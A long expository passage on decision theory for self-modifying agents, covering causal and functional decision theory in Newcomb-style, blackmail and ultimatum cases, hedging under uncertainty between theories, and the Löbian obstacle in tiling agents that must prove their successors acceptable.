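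If CDT's treatment of predictors is an error, the rewrite corrects it for scans made after the rewrite and preserves it for scans made before. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the preserved error could be expensive. A researcher obtains the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program knows this and can still rewrite itself before he decides.

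A program that refused to pay would be safe if the researcher expected the refusal. But he bases his prediction on the old code, so CDT treats the prediction as beyond the program's control. If the threat is coming anyway, a successor that pays $100 million does better than one that loses $150 million. The program therefore stays willing to pay, and the researcher, who can follow this reasoning, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a program certain of being threatened would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming one that refuses.

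### Doubts about the hybrid

The 7 a.m. cut-off is a simplification. The derivation depends on whether the rewrite causes a prediction to change, and the time matters only because causes come before their effects. The rewrite cannot affect a prediction made at 9 a.m. from a 6 a.m. scan, or the predictions of someone far away who goes on using an old copy of the code for years.

For the same reason, Arbital's summary seems too generous about what happens after 7 a.m. Suppose two agents come to think alike later in the day because they read the same books. Their choices are now correlated, but neither agent's rewrite caused the other to cooperate, so under CDT neither had a reason to install a rule that cooperates because of such a correlation. The rewrite does affect a copy made afterward, because the copy inherits the new code.

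A CDT agent chooses whatever successor code it expects to have the best effects, and that code need not resemble logical decision theory. The choice depends on whom the agent expects to meet. If it expects a rich patron who rewards programs for choosing the first option in alphabetical order, it may install a program that chooses that way.

An earlier forecast was more hopeful. According to Abram Demski's 2015 post *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, the original paper on timeless decision theory, one of the first logical decision theories, predicted that CDT agents facing problems like Newcomb's would switch to that theory. Demski argues that they would also adopt the theory's way of reasoning about logical facts. In his example, a predictor called Omega offers Sandy favorable bets on digits of pi that neither of them can yet calculate. Omega cannot enforce payment,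 so it offers a bet only if it predicts that she would pay after losing.

Sandy keeps her word on bets about ordinary events, because keeping it is part of the plan that looked best in advance. But when a calculation proves that she has lost a bet on pi, she concludes that winning was never possible and sees no reason to pay. Omega foresees this and offers her nothing. An agent that expected such losses would want to repair its reasoning about mathematics too. Demski admits that he hasn't specified Sandy's decision procedure, and that Omega's view of what she would do might be forcing the result. Even if the argument works, it concerns future bets, so it gives a CDT agent no reason to respond to predictions made before its rewrite.

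Neal's paper suggests a different doubt, about the 6 a.m. scan itself. Neal argues that a predictor could predict people almost perfectly only by simulating their thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a mind functions and not on what it is made of, the simulation would have the same experience as the person. Someone deciding between one box and two could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT recommends taking one box.

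Neal is writing about human participants, but the reasoning would also apply to a program whose 6 a.m. code the predictor runs forward to 7 a.m. Suppose the program gives itself an even chance of being the simulation and cares about the original's winnings. Choosing a one-boxing successor gains the original $1,000,000 if the program is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is the original, so the expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500. The cut-off would disappear against predictors of this kind. It would remain against predictors who rely on other evidence, such as statistics about similar agents, and Neal thinks taking both boxes is right in those cases.

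### Ten dollars to divide

Critics also claim that other agents could bully the hybrid. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT responder accepts $1, because refusing would leave it with nothing. A CDT proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything under $9 offers $9 and keeps $1. Arbital concludes that a logical decision theorist playing against a CDT agent would leave with $9 in either role if each knew the other's code.

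Rewriting itself does not solve this for the CDT agent if the opponent has already studied its original code, worked out what sort of successor it would build, and resolved to refuse less than $9 from any such successor. The agent could install a successor that insists on an equal split, but it treats the opponent's resolution as fixed. A successor that offers $5 would then get nothing and one that offers $9 would get $1, so the agent installs the one that offers $9. The opponent made the resolution because it foresaw this choice.

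The argument works only if the opponent knows the successor's ancestry and punishes the successor for it. If the opponent looks only at the new code, the rewrite can change the opponent's policy, and CDT favors installing a tougher bargainer. The successor might also conceal its origin. It is also unclear which agents count as descendants, because an agent's actions affect which other agents come to exist in many ways. Some people who build machines may be causal decision theorists, and an opponent who punished every agent they influenced might have to punish nearly everybody.

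Toughness also fails when both players try it. If each holds out for $9, they both get nothing. Arbital describes an informal compromise in which a responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer gets slightly less than $5 on average. Arbital doesn't derive this policy from first principles, so logical decision theory has no settled answer of its own when two of its followers bargain.

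### The causalist's defense

A causalist can accept the 7 a.m. calculation and still deny that it reveals a mistake in CDT. Before the scan, becoming a one-boxer raises the agent's expected winnings by $979,000, so it would be foolish to refuse. Similarly, it might be sensible to take a pill that produces a harmless false belief if somebody paid enough, even though the payment would be no evidence for the belief.

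Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. Many utilitarians think calculating the effects of each act is often a bad way to make decisions, because people would produce more happiness by following simple rules. They still think an act's effects determine whether it is right. CDT could likewise be the correct account of which acts are rational and still leave agents who follow it worse off when their choices are predicted. A causalist who takes this view rejects the self-recommendation test but agrees with Meacham's objection that an agent able to bind itself faces a different decision problem.

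The usual taunt against two-boxers is "Why ain't you rich?" Arbital quotes a reply by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits she would like to have been Irene's type, but in wishing that, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Irene could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 because her box was full, while Rachel's was empty and she could choose only between nothing and $1,000. Either of them would end up $1,000 richer by taking the extra money.

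It is still somewhat odd for a theory to prefer one plan in advance and a different act when the time comes. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021) defends CDT on this point against an example by Arif Ahmed, who favors EDT. In Ahmed's example, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, but before seeing what it has won, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

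| Plan | If she expected one box | If she expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against her | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against her | $175 | −$25 |

On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent takes one box, bets on the predictor and almost certainly ends with $125. Yet the agent is also nearly certain that the predictor expected one box, in which case taking both boxes and betting against her would have won $175. Two-boxers say that one-boxers knowingly pass up a better option, and Ahmed makes the same complaint about the CDT agent's pair of choices.

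Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once. When it chooses between the boxes, it knows that it will later bet on the predictor, so taking both would bring it only $25. It should treat its later acts like those of another person. On this view, it makes sense for the agent to hire a gunman before the predictor arrives, because it has a reason to influence its later self, even though that later self has no reason to be grateful for it.

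### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), the best-known logical decision theory, which would make the rewrite unnecessary. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. A good predictor has in effect modeled that function, so when the agent imagines acting differently, it also imagines a different prediction. The agent therefore takes one box whether the scan came at 6 a.m. or 8 a.m.

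Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which grew out of a referee report on their paper, argues that functional decision theory (FDT) gives absurd advice. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. Such blackmailers are very good at predicting who will pay, but they occasionally make mistakes, and you are sure you will never face this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

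Schwarz also doubts that FDT's followers always do better. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, and his life is then much worse than if he followed CDT.

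Schwarz also objects on technical grounds that an FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, which is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Schwarz knows of no good account of how to draw only the useful conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem.

Designers who want an agent to defy blackmailers could change its values instead of its decision theory. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others, so that it cooperates with its twin, and that has enough pride to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours. Soares and Fallenstein would disagree in the case of programs, because other people can read their code. They point out that programmers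 who could predict their program with 90% accuracy would already put it in this kind of situation.

### Judging acts and judging agents

Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory should be judged by how much utility its followers get. They accept that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could always pay people for following a rival theory, so they compare theories only on "fair" problems. In a fair problem, the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by that standard, because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

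Causalists and their critics each judge success by a standard that favors their own theory. Schwarz points out that causalists consider Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent cannot affect. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the claim that two-boxing is better whatever the box contains assumes that the agent should hold the contents fixed.

Defenders of FDT and CDT can agree on every number in a case and still disagree about what to do. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail cases, the victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 of damage, and the blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. The blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. People who would pay always receive the threat and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average. FDT recommends refusing because refusers lose less on average.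 CDT recommends paying because, once the threat has arrived, paying costs $999,000 less than refusing.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that FDT's bad outcomes are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and otherwise rarer than its good ones. Schwarz agreed that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but preferred to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, without regard to how people came to face them. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better. Schwarz thinks the population average is a sensible guide for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent, but not for someone who has to act.

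Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, answers the engineer's question for a whole population, where a policy-maker chooses which theory everybody follows and wants the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem, CDT beats EDT only if choosing CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, here 1 in 1,000. If the predictor considers only people's age, sex and education, the choice of theory doesn't affect her predictions, and CDT yields $1,000 more per person. If she can detect how the theory has changed people, EDT does much better. A causalist can accept this result because it concerns the policy-maker's choice, not what a person should do once the boxes are closed.

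The two sides disagree about what an agent controls when it makes a choice. Joyce's Rachel regards her type as a fact about her past, like the contents of the box, and sees only her act as up to her. Arbital replies that her reasoning is settling her type as she reasons. Her act may also follow from the state of the world long before she was born, yet she still regards it as up to her, so she could equally regard the outcome of her reasoning, and whatever depends on it, as up to her. For a causalist, this doesn't help, because nothing Rachel decides now will put money in an empty box.

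A causalist therefore thinks that Son-of-CDT is right to treat the 6 a.m. scan as settled, and that the original agent had no error to correct and rewrote itself only because doing so was profitable. A logical decision theorist thinks that the agent corrected only part of its error. Letting Son-of-CDT rewrite itself again would not settle the disagreement, because it would judge every proposed rewrite by the 7 a.m. standard that the two sides dispute.

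## An agent that doubts its rule and weighs several

Causalists and their critics have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, so an agent that has read both sides has little reason to be certain of either. It might have a credence, or degree of belief, of 90% in causal decision theory and 10% in evidential decision theory. The agent still has to choose, and one way is to treat the correct decision theory as another unknown, like tomorrow's weather, and hedge against being wrong about it.

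Robert Nozick suggested something like this in the 1990s, and MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, works it out in detail. Each decision theory gives every option a value. The agent multiplies each theory's value for an option by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest total:

V(o) = C(EDT)·EDT(o) + C(CDT)·CDT(o)

where C is the agent's credence in a theory and EDT(o) is the value that EDT gives to option o.

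The same procedure can guide someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. An option's choice-worthiness is how strongly a theory favors it, all things considered, and the general rule is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this rule against two rivals in cases where an agent can apply it. One is My Favorite Theory, under which the agent follows the theory it thinks is most likely to be true and ignores the rest.

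### A small doubt about CDT

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favors taking one box by $979,000 and CDT favors taking both by $1,000. If q is the agent's credence in EDT, and a dollar counts the same under both theories, the advantage of taking one box is

q·$979,000 − (1 − q)·$1,000

This is positive whenever q is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99.8% sure of CDT should therefore take one box, with an advantage of $960. The CDT agent that didn't know when the predictor would scan its code had the same threshold, but it was unsure whether its choice could affect the prediction, not whether CDT is right.

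Measuring in dollars exaggerates the difference for most people, because they get less from their second half-million than from their first. MacAskill would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million, so for him EDT's stakes are about 99 times as large as CDT's, and a 2% credence in EDT is enough.

The case for hedging is clearest when one theory ranks the options equally. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $980,000. EDT then values both choices at $990,000, while CDT favors taking both boxes by $980,000. Even someone with 90% credence in EDT seems to have nothing to lose by taking both. In another variant, the transparent box is empty, so CDT is indifferent and EDT favors taking one box by $980,000. An agent that gives both theories some credence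 will take two boxes in the first variant and one in the second, a combination that neither theory alone supports.

### Comparing the stakes

The 0.1% threshold depends on counting a dollar equally under both theories. If each theory's preference had the same weight however strong it was, the agent would need a credence above 50% in EDT to take one box. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a dollar should count equally because the two theories agree on how good each outcome is and disagree only about which probabilities to use. The theories also give an option the same value whenever it provides no evidence about anything except its effects. This gives them a common scale, which moral theories seldom have.

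When decision theories are measured on a common scale, the one with more at stake can outweigh a much more credible one. MacAskill illustrates this with two versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a wish would save a million children and the predictor is never wrong.

| Transparent box | Opaque box, if full | EDT's advice | What EDT thinks is at stake | CDT's advice | What CDT thinks is at stake |
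|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gum | A wish | Take one | A million lives | Take both | A stick of gum |
| A wish | A wish and gum | Take one | A stick of gum | Take both | A million lives |

The hedging agent leaves the gum in the first problem and takes the extra wish in the second. If it faces the two problems at once, this combination is wrong under both theories, since EDT recommends leaving both transparent boxes and CDT recommends taking both. MacAskill thinks it is the right choice anyway. He compares it to a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has. One drug cures the first disease but kills a patient with the second, another cures the second but kills a patient with the first, and a third almost completely cures either. The doctor should give the third drug, even though she knows one of the others would be better.

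*The Evidentialist's Wager* extends the argument to altruistic agents. Suppose the boxes hold doses of a cure, one in the transparent box and possibly ten in the opaque one. With a 99% accurate predictor, the stakes are 8.8 times as high under EDT as under CDT, so an agent with a 1% credence in EDT should still take both boxes. But an altruistic agent also cares what happens when others face similar choices. If it reasons as they do, its taking one box is evidence that they will too. The lives they would save count in favor of taking one box under EDT, but not under CDT, because the agent doesn't cause their choices. If taking one box raised the probability that each similar agent would do the same by one percentage point, 1,025 such agents would be enough to reverse the decision.

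MacAskill and colleagues expect far more than that. They cite philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, and conclude that altruistic agents should usually follow EDT even if they are much more confident in CDT. In an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite outcomes, any credence in EDT above zero would be enough.

A causalist might object that the scale is biased toward EDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which you have an evil twin, who faces a half-sized version of your problem and gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the work of yours. His choice matches yours, so in EDT's calculation the harm from his winnings offsets part of the good from yours. EDT's stakes fall to $4,800, while CDT's remain $10,000. The case shows that the scale can favor CDT, but they think such cases are rare. EDT would therefore usually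 win, because more consequences count as relevant under it, and an agent could end up following a theory that it considers almost certainly false.

### Doubting the rule for weighing rules

The weighing formula is the expected utility formula with decision theories in place of states of the world, so a worst-case chooser or a follower of Buchak's theory would object to it. An agent that doubts its decision rule has similar grounds for doubting its rule for weighing decision rules, and it then seems to need a further rule for weighing such weighing rules. Andrew Sepielli calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in his Philosophers' Magazine article *Should You Look Before You Leap?*

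The choice of weighing rule can affect what the agent does. In one of MacAskill's examples, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Taking one box would save about 2 million lives according to both theories. Taking both would save about 1 million according to EDT and about 3 million according to CDT. Sophie believes that she is typical and that what typical people do in these cases is good evidence for one theory or the other, so if she takes both boxes, her credence in CDT will rise to 60%.

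A causal rule for weighing theories leaves out that rise, because her choice can't make a theory true. Under this rule, taking both boxes is worth 0.51·1 + 0.49·3 = 1.98 million lives, so she should take one. An evidential rule uses the credences she would have after choosing. Taking both is then worth 0.4·1 + 0.6·3 = 2.2 million lives, so she should take both.

MacAskill points out that such cases are very unusual. If an agent is unsure only about which of these two weighing rules to use, both will nearly always recommend the same option, and then the agent doesn't need a third level. If the rules never agree at any level, he accepts that there may be no fact about which option is most rational.

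He constructs a case of this kind in which one rule maximizes expected value and the other is risk-averse and uses square roots. The rules recommend opposite options and swap recommendations at every level, forever. The example rescales each rule's numbers as it moves up a level, which is questionable when one rule uses square roots. Quadrupling every number in the starting table changes only the units, but it halves the risk-averse rule's stakes relative to the other rule's.

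### Whether the levels converge

An agent could ignore the regress if the higher levels eventually agreed. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney regards a result by Trammell as the most promising reason to hope that they do. The result assumes that the agent takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level, and that every rule gives every option a number on one shared scale. The value a rule gives an option must also lie strictly between the lowest and highest values that option received one level down, unless those are equal. Under these conditions the levels converge, though perhaps only beyond all the finite levels.

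The coin toss for 3 or 0, offered against 1 for sure, shows how this works and how it can fail. The agent has 80% credence in expected value and 20% in a cautious rule that values an option halfway between its expected value and its worst case. At each level, it applies both rules to the two values from the level below. The last column shows what happens if the remaining 20% goes to the worst-case rule instead.

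| Level | Toss under expected value | Toss under the cautious rule | Toss under expected value, with the worst-case rule as rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 0.77 |

The first two columns of values approach 1.25. From the second level on, both rules rank the toss higher, so the agent can act. The worst-case rule, however, gives the toss a value of 0 at every level, which gradually brings the other rule's value down to 0 as well. By the third level the agent prefers the sure thing, although it gives the worst-case rule only a 20% chance of being right. If the agent also gave some credence to the opposite rule, which considers only the best case, the values would stay 3 units apart forever.

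Tarsney doubts that convergence is a general solution, because many rules that philosophers take seriously don't meet its conditions. For example, My Favorite Theory doesn't compromise. An agent with unlimited reasoning power should also probably give some credence to infinitely many rules.

Economists had already met a similar regress when they tried to model people for whom working out the best choice takes effort. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines a choice between receiving $100 and receiving $200 only if a certain 500-digit number is not prime. The agent could guess, use a calculator or buy a book of algorithms. But it may not know which of these methods is worth the effort, so it also has to decide how to decide, and so on.

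Lipman adds each method of reducing the agent's uncertainty to its list of options, then adds the uncertainty about those methods to the model, and repeats. He proves that this process reaches a fixed point, where the list already includes every available method of thinking about the list. Getting there can require continuing the sequence past every finite step. Only the economist who builds the model has to consider that sequence. The agent takes the option on the final list that looks best.

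The proof requires the agent to act on its perceptions, which Lipman allows to be "totally inaccurate". The fixed point therefore makes the model consistent, but the agent's choice may still be bad. *Does optimization imply rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) treats the regress as a significant argument that an agent can optimize without being rational.

### Stopping the regress

Tarsney would stop at the second level. On this view, a rational agent responds in proportion to its beliefs about the reasons for each option, for instance by maximizing expected choice-worthiness. The requirement applies even to an agent that doubts it. Tarsney argues that some requirement must work this way because a general account of rationality must also cover people who reject it. If believing a choice rational were enough to make it rational, nobody could be wrong about rationality, and it would be hard to say what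 such beliefs were about.

This reply must separate beliefs about reasons, which affect what the agent should do, from beliefs about rationality, which don't. That is a problem for an agent unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT, because both look like theories of rationality. On a strict reading of Tarsney's view, doubt between them should have no influence on what the agent should do. To get around a similar difficulty, MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a utilitarian could treat causal and evidential utilitarianism as two moral theories, so that doubt about decision theory becomes doubt about morality. They admit that this won't work in every case, and assume that somebody will find a solution to the regress.

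The philosophers Elizabeth Harman, Brian Hedden and Brian Weatherson deny that even the second level matters. They argue that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true ought to do what the true one requires. If the same goes for decision theories, an agent doesn't need to weigh the theories it is unsure about, and no regress arises.

Tarsney's main objection uses a case by Podgorski. An agent thinks two theories are equally likely. A safe option is worth 0 under both. A risky option has two equally likely outcomes, which are worth 1 and −2 under the first theory and −2 and 1 under the second. The risky option has an expected value of −0.5 under each theory, so the safe option is better according to both. But the agent also knows that the first outcome happens if and only if the first theory is true. The risky option is therefore certain to be worth 1, yet an agent that follows the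 true theory, whichever it is, turns it down.

The denial is also little help to an agent choosing its successor. An engineer who knew the correct theory could build it in, but the agent can only install a theory it has some reason to believe.

### What the doubtful agent installs

Consider again the agent that can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. If the predictor will scan its code at 8 a.m., CDT and EDT both recommend a one-boxing successor, so the agent doesn't need to weigh them. Suppose instead that she scanned it at 6 a.m. and can predict the rewrite with 99% accuracy. Under CDT, a two-boxing successor is now worth $1,000 more. Under EDT, a one-boxing successor is worth $979,000 more, because installing one is evidence that she filled the box. An agent that weights each theory's dollar difference by its credence in that theory installs the one-boxer if its credence in EDT is above about 0.1%.

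But the agent shouldn't install EDT outright. An EDT successor would leave the extra wish in MacAskill's second problem, which the agent thinks would probably result in a million more deaths. When the predictions have already been made, each theory values installing a rule exactly as it values the choice the rule will make. The agent therefore prefers a successor that weighs the theories as it does, with the same credences. If those credences are wrong, the successor inherits the mistake unless it learns something new.

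My Favorite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory has the highest credence, could make matters worse. An agent with a 51% credence in CDT would choose its successor using CDT alone, which gives it no reason to preserve its 49% credence in other theories. A single rewrite could therefore make a slight preference for CDT permanent.

The agent could also postpone the rewrite and think. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. An agent that follows CDT or EDT without hedging wouldn't buy it, because under either theory it is better to act at once and save the $5. An agent that weighs the theories has a reason to buy it. Without the book, such an agent with 10% credence in EDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The book has a 90% chance of proving CDT correct, in which case the agent would take both boxes and,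 according to CDT, gain $1,000. The book is therefore worth up to $900. Whatever the agent's credences, the answer is never worth more than about $999 in this problem, because the most it can do is correct a mistake about a fairly close choice.

Waiting can lose the agent money if a predictor is about to read its code. Suppose the agent is still undecided at 8 a.m., and the predictor can foresee what the book will persuade it to do. If the book supports CDT, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent loses about $979,000 that it could have secured by rewriting itself at 7. With a 90% chance of that result, the expected loss is about $881,000. The agent should commit itself to one-boxing for the coming scan and leave its other questions open.

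The book is also unusually reliable, but an agent's own further thinking may not be. Lipman's agent may misjudge both how hard a calculation is and whether its calculator can do it.

### Verdicts as evidence

All of these results depend on the agent's credences, and philosophers usually defend their own credences by appealing to verdicts about cases. In one well-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost certain that he isn't one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. CDT implies that he should press the button, but most people think he shouldn't. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is harmless but indicates a fatal condition. Most people think smoking is permissible in this case, but according to EDT it isn't.

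MacAskill argues that hedging between CDT and EDT explains both verdicts. He estimates from his own preferences that the stakes are about 10 times as high under EDT as under CDT in the smoking case, 99 times in Newcomb's problem and more than 99 times in Paul's button case. People with a small credence in EDT would then side with CDT about smoking and with EDT about the button. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT.

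If this is right, a strong verdict in favor of one-boxing is weak evidence for EDT. MacAskill tests his own verdict with evenly matched stakes, putting $10 in the transparent box and possibly $20 in the opaque one. He once called himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", but he feels almost no pull toward one-boxing in this case. He begins to feel it only when the opaque box might hold 20 times as much as the transparent one, which corresponds to a credence in EDT of about 5% if the predictor is perfect.

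Using verdicts in this way also faces a more basic objection. The verdict that an agent should take one box is a claim that its reasons for doing so outweigh its reasons against. The verdict can't be one of those reasons, so it adds nothing to them. If a decision theory has been adjusted until it delivers the desired verdicts, the fact that it delivers them is no evidence that it weighs the agent's reasons correctly.

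Verdicts can still help people find reasons. The smoking verdict suggests that an agent shouldn't choose an act merely because it would be good news. The verdict that an agent should cooperate with its exact copy suggests that the agent can in some sense control what the copy does. People can then judge whether these ideas are plausible apart from the cases that suggested them.

A defender of verdicts could reply that a strong hunch may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. A chess master's hunches deserve this trust because the master has tested thousands of them against results. Nobody has similar experience with Newcomb's problem, and results alone wouldn't settle it, since causalists already agree that one-boxers leave richer and still favor two-boxing.

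An agent examining the rule it follows has even less reason to trust its own verdicts, since the rule may have produced them. If an agent has always followed CDT, its sense that two-boxing is obvious is poor evidence for CDT. It would learn more from finding that its rule relies on a premise it has no independent reason to accept, or that the rule fails by its own standard, as the worst-case rule does when it chooses a guaranteed 2 over a guaranteed 3.

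Even these tests rely on intuition at some point, because the agent has to find some premises plausible without further argument. Someone who distrusts verdicts can say that a principle at least identifies what makes an option worth choosing, which a verdict does not. But CDT and EDT each rest on such a principle, one about effects and the other about evidence, so an agent that finds both principles plausible will still have to divide its credence between the two theories.

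## An agent that must prove its successor acceptable

An agent that can't settle which decision theory is right could approve only the changes that it can prove will achieve its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents of this kind in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted an agent that would approve successors much like itself, with the same goal, so that the design would repeat indefinitely. The most straightforward version of such an agent could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

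### The missing premise

The agent in the model has a goal, G, and reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A computer can check whether a string of symbols is a proof in T. The agent performs an action b only if T proves the statement "if b happens, then G comes about".

One of its possible actions is to build a successor with the same theory, the same goal and the same rule. The agent may do this only if it can prove that building the successor leads to G. The natural argument has five steps:

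1. If the agent builds the successor, the successor will perform some action b.
2. The successor performs b only if T proves that b leads to G.
3. So T proves that b leads to G.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so b really does lead to G.
5. The successor performs b, so G comes about.

The agent can establish the second and third steps by reading the successor's code, and we can suppose it knows the successor will take some action. The fourth step is the problem. If the agent knew which action the successor would take, it could prove directly that this action leads to G. But an agent must usually approve a more capable successor without knowing what it will do, so it needs a general reason to trust T's proofs.

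The same gap appears in simpler situations. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only once it has verified some sentence. The machine builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine still can't act, because the report establishes that the sentence is provable, not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. The same problem applies to proofs the machine could write itself. If it has a short proof that an astronomically long proof of the sentence exists, it can't act until it has written out the long one.

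### Löb's theorem

People who use T happily assume that its theorems are true, so it is tempting to let the agent prove this too. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules that out. Write □A for "T proves A". The premise that the agent needs is then □A → A, meaning that if T proves A, A is true. According to the theorem,

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

So T can prove that its proofs of A are trustworthy only if it can prove A itself, and then the agent doesn't need the premise.

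The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's result as saying that a sufficiently strong theory cannot prove its own consistency. This applies only to consistent theories, since an inconsistent one proves everything. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove A. T proves A exactly when adding "A is false" produces a contradiction, so the enlarged theory also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

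If T proved □A → A for every statement A, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. An agent using such a theory could prove that every action leads to its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

### Trust that runs down

The agent can still trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can complete the five-step argument for a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve any successor of its own kind.

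Starting with a stronger theory doesn't help much. A theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can prove each of them trustworthy, but not itself. The first successor therefore has to use one of the numbered theories, and each later successor has to use a lower-numbered one until none are left.

The agents lose the ability to approve successors even if every theory in the series is true and every approval is correct. The worst-case chooser facing a single coin toss kept its decision rule because it preferred that rule. This agent may prefer its rule just as strongly, but it can't pass the rule on.

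A designer could let the agent trust itself without proof, but the agent might then put off a necessary task forever. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes this failure as the "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, and any day will do. It considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which will act only if it has proved that somebody will press the button. Today's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A designer therefore needs a form of trust strong enough to allow safe rewrites but too weak to allow endless delay.

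### Ways around the obstacle

Weaver first considers letting the machine act not only when it proves a sentence permitting the action, but also when it proves that such a sentence is provable. This deals with the assistant and the very long proof, but not with general statements. The machine can prove that, for every number g that encodes a string of symbols, the claim "g is not a proof that 0 = 1" is provable. Either g is not such a proof, which a finite check will confirm, or it is, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But the general statement that no g is such a proof amounts to the theory's consistency, which the machine can't prove.

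Weaver's own solution adds the notion of a sentence being "assertible", meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring A from the fact that A is assertible. It also gives up the assumption that every claim about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the theory can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets the machine act whenever a sentence that would permit the action is assertible. This rule covers general statements as well as the assistant's report. Its drawbacks are that the logic is weaker and that the machine acts on sentences it may never be able to assert outright.

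A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than an assistant, because the first agent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make. The simplest solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. Weaver suggests that for self-modification, this could mean letting the machine rewrite only certain parts of its code.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted successors that act, and described two endless series of agents in which each can justify building the next. In the first, the agents' theories grow weaker but never fall below a fixed level. Roughly, the agents count down to an event that they can't rule out but that mathematicians expect never to happen, such as someone finding a contradiction in standard set theory. This works, but the event is unrelated to whether a successor is safe.

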